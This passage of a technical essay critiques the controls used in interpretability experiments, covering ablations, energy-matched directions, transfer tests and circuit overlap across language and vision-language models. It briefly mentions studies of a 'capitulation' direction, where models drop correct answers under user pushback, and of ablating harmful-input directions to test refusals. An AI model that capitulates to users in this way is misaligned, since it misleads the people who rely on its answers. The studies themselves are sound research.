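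The sign of the effect is therefore stable, but its size varies. The fair comparison for the energy-matched axes' −1.9 is the 15.2 from the same run, because using the 33.2 from layer 5 would exaggerate the contrast.

#### How the researchers chose the layer and the dose

The researchers singled out layer 5 by removing the axis from blocks of layers and then from one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 lowered navigation performance by 27.6 points, compared with about 21 at layers 6 and 7 and no more than 6 at any earlier layer. The largest effect found in such a search tends to be an overestimate, although the losses at layers 6 and 7 suggest that the effect at layer 5 was not due to chance.

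The researchers tested the control axes at the layers that suited the vision-language axis, without searching for the best layers for each control. Some random directions might have produced a larger difference at other layers. A stricter comparison would search all layers for every control axis and compare the best results.

The dose is the fraction of each vector's position along the axis that the ablation subtracts. The researchers used a full dose in six of the ten models, including Chameleon-7B. For the others, they generally tried several doses and kept the smallest one that reliably damaged the spatial task without making both tasks collapse. Because this rule favours selective results, they checked for overfitting by choosing doses again on 125 prompts and testing them on another 125. In Emu3 and Janus-Pro, the tasks still differed by 9.6 to 20.0 points.

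In another model, Liquid, the result depended heavily on the dose. When the researchers removed its axis from layers 21 to 27, increasing the dose from 0.50 to 0.55 reduced navigation accuracy from 44.8% to 8.8%, while true-or-false accuracy hardly changed. A full dose reduced both to almost zero, so someone who tested only that dose would have concluded that the axis was a hub. Chameleon-7B had no such threshold. Its navigation accuracy had fallen by 24.8 points at a dose of 0.6 and fell by at most 5 more at higher doses.

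#### Accuracy below chance

No control axis can fix one weakness in the Chameleon result. The intact model answered only 42% of the yes-or-no navigation questions correctly, and the ablated model answered 14.4% correctly, while guessing would give 50%. A model that had lost only its information about positions should do no worse than guessing. The ablation must also have changed how often the model gives each answer, or stopped it from giving a usable one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts explain part of the change on the yes-or-no tasks.

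The true-or-false expressions are not much of a control either, because the intact model got only 38.8% of them right in one run and so had little ability to lose. Other tasks in the same collection are more informative. When the researchers ran all 27 with the axis removed from layers 0 to 7, accuracy on navigation fell by 20.7 points, more than on any other task. Accuracy on judging whether arguments are valid, which the intact model did well at 84.0%, rose by 2.7 points.

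Stronger evidence for an effect on spatial reasoning comes from Qwen3-VL-8B. The model answered four-choice questions about what a person would see from another position. Removing its vision-language axis lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3% on an easy set and from 68.7% to 26.0% on a hard one, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model still gave complete answers to nearly every question. Removing five random directions changed accuracy by no more than 4 points, but these directions were not energy-matched, so the size of the removed component could still explain the drop.

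An effect that no random direction reproduces may still not be specific to the task under study. In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, removing the axis reduced accuracy at recalling the colours and materials of described objects from 100% to 29%, although these questions involve no spatial relations. Three random directions left accuracy at 100%.

#### Control axes for restoring a behaviour

Researchers need control axes when they restore a direction as well as when they remove it. After removing the axis at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed amount along it at layer 6. This recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points that navigation had lost in that session. Adding the same amount along each of 22 random directions recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the recovery does not show that the axis carries what the model was missing. The researchers therefore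 base their claim about the axis on the removals.

Their other energy-matched comparison, in the larger Chameleon-30B, has a different problem. They built an axis from the contrast between navigation prompts and true-or-false prompts, removed it, and tested five other tasks. The average change in score was 6.3 points higher on the control tasks than on the spatial tasks, compared with −1.1 points when they removed energy-matched directions. Almost all of that 6.3-point difference came from improvements of 2.4 and 9.6 points on the two control tasks, while the three spatial tasks changed by 0.0, −1.2 and +0.4 points. Removing the axis had an unusual effect, but it barely harmed the spatial tasks that the axis was supposed to support.

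### Axes that do broad damage

BAGEL and Janus-Pro each have an understanding path, which encodes images so the model can answer questions about them, and a generation path, which produces new images. Zhang and colleagues built a separate vision-language axis for each path. Removing the generation axis hurt spatial tasks more than controls, by 16.8 points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. Removing the understanding axis did not have this selective effect in either model.

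In Janus-Pro, the understanding axis reflects a difference in vector length more than in meaning. At the first layer, the average image vector had a length of about 114 and the average text vector about 14, so subtracting the text vector from the image vector gives a direction close to that of the image vector. Subtracting half of each position's component along this axis in the first eight layers made the model answer "Yes" to every navigation question. On the true-or-false expressions, the model produced repetitive fragments and its accuracy fell to zero.

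A similar ablation in later layers of Janus-Pro lowered accuracy by 56.0 points on finding translation errors, 24.0 on navigation and 20.7 on recognising sarcasm. Accuracy would fall on such different tasks if the axis were a hub, but it might also have fallen because the ablation removed a large part of every vector. Ablating energy-matched axes for comparison, or setting the component to its mean instead of zero, could help to distinguish these explanations.

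In BAGEL, the understanding axis nearly coincided with a dominant direction of variation. Zhang and colleagues calculated the principal components of the differences between text and image vectors across many examples. The first component accounted for 53% of the variation, and its cosine similarity with the understanding axis was above 0.85 at layers 21 to 26. Removing the axis lowered performance on control tasks by 10.9 points more than on spatial tasks, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Removing the first 16 components together lowered performance by 32.3 points on control tasks and 19.7 on spatial tasks.

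These results suggest that the variance along a direction helps predict how broad the damage from removing it will be. Removing dominant components did similar harm in BAGEL's generation path, lowering control-task scores by 56 to 74 points whether the researchers removed one component or 32. Removing the generation axis, which was less closely aligned with the first component, had a more selective effect. In Chameleon-7B, the axis held very little variance, and the model could still perform most control tasks without it.

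Qwen3-VL-8B fits this pattern less well. At layer 8 its vision-language axis has a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the first principal component, yet removing the axis lowered accuracy by 75.7 points on questions about coloured objects and raised it by 2.0 points on a set of logic puzzles. The model's accuracy on these yes-or-no puzzles was only 48.6% before the ablation, so a loss of reasoning would not have shown up in the score, though a complete collapse probably would have. High variance is a reason to suspect that an ablation will do broad damage, but testing for that damage requires measurements on other tasks.

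### Comparisons in three other experiments

Jalal-Kamali's ablation of Llama's tendency to ask clarifying questions used only random directions as controls. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 clarifying questions in the two sets of 50 prompts, compared with 9 and 5 for the fitted direction. It still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the responses, so the ablation was taking effect. Jalal-Kamali says the random direction has equal norm, which means only that both directions are unit vectors.

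Llama-3.3-70B's stream vector has 8,192 entries, so a random direction holds about 0.012% of its squared length on average. The fitted direction was the difference between two groups of real activations, and it probably holds much more. The experiment shows that removing a direction from all 80 layers is not enough by itself to stop the model asking questions, but it does not show that the model would keep asking them after losing a different direction with as large a share of the squared length as the fitted one.

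Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used a direction that had failed validation. They studied capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong one. For each question that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation when the model kept its answer from the average when it capitulated. They averaged these differences across questions to get a direction.

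Before the ablation, they tested how well the direction distinguished the two outcomes on questions it had not been fitted to. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen capitulation scores higher than a randomly chosen refusal to give in. Guessing gives 0.5, and they required at least 0.70. They then removed the direction from every layer:

| Model | AUROC | Change in capitulation rate, in points | 95% interval |
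|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Aamir and Bin Adil take the lack of a clear effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B as evidence that the ablation in Qwen2.5-7B removed something specific. But the 1.5B direction, which failed validation, comes from a different model, so removing it does not show what removing another direction from the 7B model would do. A direction that failed validation could be a demanding control if it came from the same model, because it would come from the same procedure and the same kind of contrast.

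The two models' effects are not clearly different either. They differ by 2.7 points, and the widths of the two intervals imply an uncertainty of about 5 points either way in that difference. A better control would be a direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself that failed the same test, preferably one with as much variance as the direction that passed.

Random directions can be hard to beat as a comparison, although so far it has seemed that almost any real direction would beat them. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to complete strings of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Linear probes could read from the stream both how many brackets were open and how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure.

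Removing a small subspace that encoded this distance had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions reduced it substantially. One likely reason is that these models were very narrow, with stream vectors of at most 64 entries. In 64 dimensions, a random two-dimensional subspace holds about 3% (2/64) of the variance on average, compared with 0.05% in 4,096 dimensions. The random subspace also overlaps slightly with every direction the model uses. The distance subspace could have held less variance, or variance that mattered less to the answer.

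The random subspaces show that the models were sensitive to ablation, which makes the lack of damage from removing the distance subspace more convincing. They also show that removing a direction may not matter even when a quantity can be read from it. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) reports a similar gap in vision-language models, where removing directions that detected harmful inputs almost perfectly either left refusals intact or made the output incoherent.

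Sharma and colleagues found that attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket was necessary in the bracket models. Blocking it lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points. The distance subspace may still play a part, because further interventions suggested that the second layer's attention head uses the depth and distance directions to determine where to attend.

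## Why selective damage still does not identify the computation

Researchers can check ablation results against a known answer in a computer chip, unlike in a brain or a language model. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and checked whether the system drew the first frame of each.

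| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511 transistors, one more than the chip has. In a cross-task ablation, the 1,560 transistors would look like hubs and the 186 like specialised mechanisms, because disabling one of the 186 stops one game and leaves two control tasks intact. Noise cannot explain the difference, because the simulated processor is deterministic.

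Yet Jonas and Kording point out that no transistor on the chip is dedicated to Donkey Kong. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as binary adders, which any program can use. Suppose that Pitfall is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction while starting up. The transistors behind that instruction will seem specific to Pitfall until someone tests a fourth game that also uses it. Jonas and Kording therefore doubt that the pattern would generalise to other games. They think they would learn more from ablations if they could make the processor repeat a single operation, because a whole game mixes many.

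Forcing a transistor on also sends a wrong signal to the rest of the circuit, so some failures may be the equivalent of spoofing in a language model. The comparison with language models is limited because engineers designed the chip's parts for general use, while a model's components develop in training. A component that serves a single behaviour is therefore more plausible in a model than on the chip, but selective damage alone doesn't show that a component does so.

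### Roles that cause the same damage

Suppose a component passes both kinds of control. Removing it damages clock arithmetic much more than other tasks, which gives it a large specificity gap, and removing comparison components of similar size does no such damage. When the model answers "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?", the component could still have any of several roles:

| Role | Example | Another task that needs it |
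|---|---|---|
| Supplies an input | Copies "5:00" to the end of the prompt | Repeating a time from the prompt |
| Holds context | Marks the prompt as being about clock times | Saying which of two times is earlier |
| Supports the answer's format | Raises the scores of all clock times | Reading a departure time from a timetable |
| Carries out the operation | Adds 3 to 5 | Working out 5 + 3 |

A researcher can use the tasks in the last column as further controls, but this works only for roles the researcher has thought of, and some roles are very hard to separate this way. For example, damaging a component that signals that the task is addition affects almost exactly the same prompts as damaging a component that does the adding. To distinguish them, a researcher has to find out what the component's activation contains, for instance by moving it into another prompt.

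### Quirke's four tests

Quirke ranks the evidence for an attention head's role in four steps, of which the last is the most demanding:

| Test | What the researcher does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Sets the head's output to zero at every token | The behaviour depends on the head |
| Decodability | Trains a simple classifier to recognise the task from the head's output | The output differs between tasks |
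| Same-prompt repair | Zeroes the head, then restores its normal output at some of the tokens | The head's output matters at those tokens |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Inserts the head's output from one prompt into another that asks for a different operation | The output can change which operation the model performs |

Decoding a variable from a component adds only limited evidence that the component computes it. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching rate closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they knew that none of the five they showed was directly related to that brightness. Quirke's classifiers identified the type of task from the selected heads with 76 to 93% accuracy, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well.

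The experiments covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct) and five families of 25 prompts each: arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties such as odd and even, dates, and clock times. About eight of the 15 combinations of model and family received the transfer test with its full set of controls.

#### The clock-time heads in Qwen

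Removing Qwen's five clock-time heads did 1.875 nats of damage on clock arithmetic and at most 0.486 on any other family, and the heads did well on the first three tests. The highest-ranked of the five, a head in the first layer, seemed to matter while the model was processing the question. Restoring its normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing the head, while restoring that output at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. For all five heads together, the figures were 72% and 48%.

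Quirke then moved the first-layer head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. Suppose the first prompt asks for the time 3 hours after 5:00 and the second asks for the time 3 hours before 5:00. If the head's output makes the model add, the model should answer the second prompt with 8:00 instead of 2:00. In the experiment, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability. Without a control, this increase would look like a successful transfer of addition.

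The control used a source prompt that asked for the same operation as the target prompt. Moving the head's output therefore could not change the operation, yet the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 nats, slightly more than before. These similar increases do not by themselves rule out that the head computes the result, because moving a computed result would raise the source's answer both times. But the transfer also raised the scores of impossible answers and of distractors that had the right format, which moving a computed result should not do. Quirke concludes that the head's output carried broad information about its prompt, not the instruction to add.

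#### Other heads

Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads for which restoring the output at the prompt repaired most of the damage. None of them cleanly transferred the operation. These are the results for single heads:

| Model and task | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 95% | +0.126 |
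| Llama, properties of numbers | 100% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons (layer 6) | 104% | −0.015 |
| Llama, comparisons (layer 8) | 95% | −0.210 |

The Mistral comparison head had a small positive effect, but for this head too, a control that kept the same relation changed the scores at least as much. The heads with no effect or a negative effect may help the model process the prompt without carrying information that would redirect the model's output on another prompt.

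Zeroing one head in layer 23 of Qwen lowered the log-probability of correct answers to arithmetic problems by 0.259 nats. Restoring the head's output at the answer's tokens reversed all of this drop, while restoring it at the prompt's tokens reversed about 2%, so Quirke describes the head's role as supporting the answer. Whether the head was selective for arithmetic depended on the measure. Zeroing it lowered log-probability more on arithmetic than on the other families. But when Quirke counted wrong answers on a larger set of problems, zeroing the head made 9.2% of the arithmetic answers wrong and up to 10.0% of the answers in a control family, mostly because of clock times.

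#### What the failed transfers leave open

A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected a real one. Quirke tested this with a function vector, a direction that represents a task and can make a model perform it in a new prompt. Quirke computed the vector by averaging Qwen's activations over prompts that demonstrated a comparison task. Adding it on prompts that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%, so some internal states can carry a task into a new context. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the success rate was zero with or without the vector.

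This difference matters because every clock-time prompt says whether to add or subtract, so the head's output had to override that instruction. To test whether such an override is possible, Quirke trained small two-layer transformers to add and subtract single digits and output only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the network stored the choice of operation compactly in the residual stream. Adding the corresponding direction made this network switch operation 94% of the time, up from 4%, while the best random direction of the same length reached 33%. The other two networks did not store the choice compactly, so they could not be used for this test.

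Neither positive control matches the main experiment, which tried to override an instruction in a large model by changing the output of attention heads. The method might miss a real instruction there, such as when several heads carry it and changing one leaves the original instruction in the others. Quirke tried sets of five heads in some cases, but did not test whether MLP blocks or larger groups of components carry the instruction.

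A head could also carry out the operation and still fail the transfer test. The test moves only the head's output, but the operation might lie in how the head's weights process their input. If a head adds two numbers, for example, moving its output would transfer the sum without the ability to add. The test is therefore best suited to claims that a component selects an operation, and a failure is weaker evidence against claims that it performs one.

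Quirke also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream that distinguished addition from subtraction in problems of the form (a ± b) × c. Adding the direction produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials, whichever operation Quirke tried to induce. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 10.9%, so a large effect is unlikely. Problems of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result. However, one of the two interventions on (a ± b) × c hardly affected the output, so its failure is not very informative.

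### Transfers that work through a dormant pathway

A successful transfer can mislead too, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a small network that copies its input. For an input x, the network computes three hidden numbers and combines them:

hidden numbers = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third number carries the signal. The first also equals x, but it is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero in normal use but would affect the output if something changed it.

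The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected number with the dormant one and leaves out the third. Suppose we transfer the position along v from a run with input 5 to a run with input 1. The hidden numbers in the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, matching the network's output for input 5. Yet the network never uses v to copy its input in normal operation. The transfer works because the first number differs between the runs, so moving along v changes the second number, which affects the output.

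The same direction passes Quirke's other three tests. The position along v is x/√2, so the input can be decoded from it. Removing v from the hidden numbers leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every input. Putting back what the ablation removed restores the right answer. A direction can therefore seem necessary because ablating it switches on a dormant pathway. Setting the position along v to its mean does not avoid this problem, because the output is then always the mean input.

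#### The name task in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the task about Mary and John, where GPT-2 small must track which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying an activation's position along it from one prompt to another changes the answer in the intended way. They trained one direction on the neurons of layer 8's MLP block, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another on the residual stream after that layer.

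The table shows the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that each transfer removed. A figure above 100% means the wrong name came out ahead on average, and a negative figure means the right name's lead grew.

| What the transfer replaced | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Position along its causally connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
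| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, the learned direction has a large effect, but replacing all the neurons' activations at once has almost none. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect anything later. Most of the direction's effect disappears when the part of it in these disconnected dimensions is removed.

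The residual-stream direction does much better. Its connected part is the part that can affect where the three main name-copying heads attend. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything the model has computed at a token position must pass through it, and they found no part of it that is disconnected from all later components.

They considered another explanation for the MLP result, that the block really uses two signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Finding such a direction therefore gives little evidence about what the block learned.

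#### The dispute over the "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a model's activations naturally vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so even a correct direction may have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with the third hidden number in the copying network, which carries the signal. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and transferring that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test. But this calculation uses the connected part at its shortened length. A transfer along a direction normally requires rescaling it to a length of 1, and the output is then 5. The same is true of the connected part of v. The test therefore does not distinguish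 the correct direction from the misleading one in this network, with or without rescaling.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a simple example, because rotating the hidden numbers would make v the direction that carries the signal. In a transformer, the equivalent rotation would mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. Their argument therefore assumes that heads and MLP blocks are meaningful units, and it relies mainly on the experiments with real models.

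On the name task, transferring the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the choice, so one that removes nearly half the lead matters even if the answer rarely changes. Both groups nevertheless conclude that the MLP block holds hardly any information about the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the success rate was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block.

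Makelov and colleagues also used DAS directions to change facts in GPT-2 XL, for instance to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction might only produce the second fact's answer, and it would probably not work on other facts. This is a good reason to test learned directions on new examples, as Makelov and colleagues did on the name task.

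#### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in two runs, and let w show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each entry. For a small difference,

effect of transferring the position along d ≈ (w·d) × (Δ·d)

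where d has length 1. The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can exceed the whole only if the remaining directions together push the output back.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Transferring the whole activation has an effect of 1. Transferring only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and transferring only the component at right angles to that direction has an effect of −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, transferring the whole activation has no effect, but transferring only the component along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, in the same way as in the MLP block.

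Standard DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it tends to find such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer on a set of film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole activation. This removed most of the excess effect across fourteen models.

A researcher who finds a direction with an unusually large effect should therefore transfer the whole activation for comparison, and should not treat a larger effect from the direction alone as evidence that it cleanly isolates a concept. The comparison can still miss a dormant pathway, as it does in the copying network, where transferring the position along v and transferring all three hidden numbers both give 5.

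### A state that seems to supply an input

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) combines a selective ablation with a transfer, which helps to show what the ablated state contributes. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt contained a passage in one of 20 languages and a table that assigned symbols to four of them. One task was to name the passage's language, and another was to give the symbol for that language. The control task was to say whether the passage contained a question mark.

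Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at layer 39 with its average over other prompts for the same task. Accuracy at naming the language fell from 98% to 38%, and accuracy at giving the symbol fell by 12 points. Accuracy on the control task rose by 8 points. The state at layer 39 therefore seems to matter for reporting the language but not for finding a question mark.

The control may be weaker than it looks, because the average state for this task could favour "No" if most of the passages contain no question mark. The model would then do well, or even better than before, without any information about the particular passage.

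Mazaheri checked that the control task could register damage by setting the output of the layer-39 MLP block to zero. This lowered accuracy on the question-mark task by 22 points and left both language tasks unchanged. The two results do not establish a double dissociation, because one comes from mean ablation and the other from zero ablation. In the toy network with a shared gain, switching between these methods changed whether the same component looked shared or specialised. The 22-point loss might come from a value the later layers had never received, and it does not show that the question-mark task could reveal damage from mean ablation. A cleaner comparison would use the same method on both components.

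The transfer experiment is better evidence of the state's role. Mazaheri took the residual-stream state from a prompt with a passage in another language and inserted it at the end of the target prompt. For transfers at layers 39 to 45, the model chose the symbol that the target prompt's table assigned to the other language 23 to 40 percentage points more often than it chose a typical wrong symbol. The source prompt had a different table, so the model could not have copied this answer from it and must have looked up the new language after the transfer. The state at layer 39 therefore supplies an input to the lookup, which would also explain why removing it damages both tasks that need the language.

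The readability of the language in later layers is a poor guide to this role. Transferring only the attention output at layer 39 made the other language nearly as readable as transferring the whole stream did, but it changed the answer to the predicted symbol in only 1 of 80 cases, compared with 29 for the whole stream.

Mazaheri also tested a candidate for the direction that carries the language, using the readout method behind the J-space, a set of concepts that the model can report. Removing the other language's direction during the transfer reduced the effect by 19 to 46%. Removing the same amount along a random direction, an energy-matched control, had almost no effect. Removing the directions for other languages, a control for meaning, also had almost no effect on average. At least half of the effect remained after the other language's direction was removed, so something else in the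 stream also carries information that the lookup uses, and Mazaheri does not identify it.

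## Whether a component used by many tasks can have a definite function

A component can have a definite function even if ablating it damages many tasks. Suppose an attention head copies a word from earlier in the prompt to the answer, and every task in an experiment needs this step. Ablating the head damages all the tasks, so it fails a cross-task test even though it has a definite function, copying. The head is a hub because many computations depend on it, but it is also a specialised mechanism because it matters only to behaviours that use copying. Jonas and Kording's processor has similar parts, such as a binary adder, which performs addition and can serve every game.

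If ablating a component damages arithmetic and translation equally, a researcher can reject the claim that the component is specific to arithmetic. The component could still have a definite function that both tasks use, such as copying.

### Sorting tasks by the operation they need

To test the claim about copying, a researcher can choose control tasks by the operation they need instead of by their topic. In the pairs below, both prompts have the same answer, but only one of them contains it:

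| Answer | Prompt that contains the answer | Prompt that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | "Anna flew to Rome. The city Anna flew to is" | "The capital of Italy is" |
| 69 | "The box holds 69 coins. The number of coins in the box is" | "56 + 13 =" |
| red | "Tom's car is red. The colour of Tom's car is" | "The colour of a ripe strawberry is" |

Ablating a copying head should mainly damage the prompts that contain the answer. A component that merely raises the scores of city names would affect both prompts about Rome. These invented figures show the points of accuracy lost after ablating a copying head or a hub that serves both kinds of prompt:

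| Topic | Copying head, answer in prompt | Copying head, answer not in prompt | General hub, answer in prompt | General hub, answer not in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42 | 2 | 23 | 21 |
| Numbers | 39 | 3 | 20 | 22 |
| Colours | 41 | 5 | 24 | 22 |

Averaging by topic gives losses of 22, 21 and 23 points for both components, so both look like hubs. Averaging by operation separates them, since the copying head's losses are 40.7 points when the answer is in the prompt and 3.3 when it isn't, while the general hub's are 22.3 and 21.7.

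The researcher has to name the operation before the ablation, and the description has to imply that the model will still perform some tasks afterward. Otherwise, the researcher can explain away damage to any control task by widening the description. For example, "copies words" might become "moves information between positions", which is true of every attention head.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) groups tasks by operation in this way. It found that several kinds of grammatical agreement share units, as would be expected if the units serve agreement in general. Ablating the top 1% of units for a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance on judging sentences by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The average drop from ablating the top units ranged from 0.76% to 20.91% across the seven models. Showing that these units serve agreement,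 and not grammar or text in general, would also require tasks without agreement on which performance holds up after the ablation.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

The best-known argument from shared parts to a shared algorithm comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the name task about Mary and John with a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of three coloured objects and gives the colour of one. They traced the important attention heads backwards from the answer and found similar steps in both tasks:

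| Step | Name task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | The name that occurs twice | The object that occurs in both the list and the question |
| Direct the copying heads | Inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name | Content gatherer heads steer attention towards the right colour |
| Copy a word to the answer | The other name | The object's colour |

Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Merullo and colleagues concluded that the model solves the tasks in much the same way.

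Alternatively, both tasks may merely need the same parts. Li and Subramani found identical circuits of heads and blocks for the name task and for true-or-false expressions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. The 78% also leaves out the MLP blocks, because it was measured by tracing only attention heads.

Further evidence is that other tasks shared fewer components. In a task about which years could follow a given year, only 3 of the circuit's 18 components were also in the name circuit, and 4 were in the colour circuit. So not every task needs the heads that the name and colour circuits share.

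The other was an attempt to improve GPT-2 Medium's performance on the colour task. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal across all the colours. The researchers took three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of any word it attends to, and made all four divide their attention between the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

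The accuracy alone is not very informative, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Changing only the score-lowering head, which acts directly on the answer, raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads gave better evidence, because it raised accuracy to 81.5% and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This suggests that the inhibition and copying heads can interact in the same way on both tasks, which a count of shared heads could not show.

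#### When the copying heads do more than copy

A task about capital cities shows how hard it can be to tell which operation a task needs. Seven heads brought the capital to the end of prompts such as "The capital of France is", and four of them were also copying heads in the name and colour tasks. These prompts do not contain the capital, so a researcher might have used the task as a control that needs no copying.

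According to the researchers, early MLP blocks add information about the capital at the position of "France", and the heads then move it to the end. If they are right, "copies words" is too narrow a description of these heads. A fairer control would be a task that needs no information from earlier positions, such as continuing "San" with "Francisco".

#### Shared algorithms without shared heads

The name and colour tasks overlapped less in larger models. They shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, five of the name task's top ten heads behaved the same way on the colour task. Four copied words and one suppressed them. Two tasks can therefore use similar steps while relying mainly on different heads.

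*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. The overlap among the name task, the colour task and a task about objects in boxes averaged 0.27, compared with a median of 0.11 for all pairs of tasks. The 0.27 is not directly comparable with the earlier 78%, because these circuits consist of connections between components, and two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

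Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". Removing the connections that all the circuits shared cut each circuit by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The backbone therefore makes up much of the circuits but doesn't account for all the overlap between particular tasks.

They also kept only one task's circuit, replaced all other activations with those from a corrupted prompt, and measured performance on another task. If two tasks use the same algorithm, one task's circuit should be able to perform the other task. The name, colour and box tasks grouped much less clearly on this measure than on overlap. This is only weak evidence against a shared algorithm, because a circuit that lacks one necessary step can fail completely. The name circuit in GPT-2 Medium, for example, does not include the content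 gatherer heads.

Two tasks may also share only their last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads chosen on symbolic prompts also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language. Both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the result does not show whether the heads combined evidence or helped produce the answer. The name and colour tasks both end by copying a word from the prompt, which could explain why they share copying heads even if the model chooses the word differently in each.

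### Units that almost any text may need

If every available task needs a component, no control task can show what is special about it. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) came close to this situation in *The LLM Language Network*, when they looked for units that specialise in language. They adapted a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. For each of 18 models, they compared activations on 240 twelve-word sentences with activations on 240 strings of twelve invented words, then selected the units whose activation was most reliably higher for sentences.

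A unit is one entry of the residual-stream vector after one layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector has 131,072 units, so 1% is about 1,311. The researchers ablated the selected units in ten models and give examples of the resulting text for five. With the selected 1% ablated, none of the five could continue "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B, for instance, repeated the word "fool". With the same number of random units ablated, they still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" or something close to it.

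Removing even 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three collections of language tests. The effect size was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for removing random units.

#### A language mechanism or a general dependence

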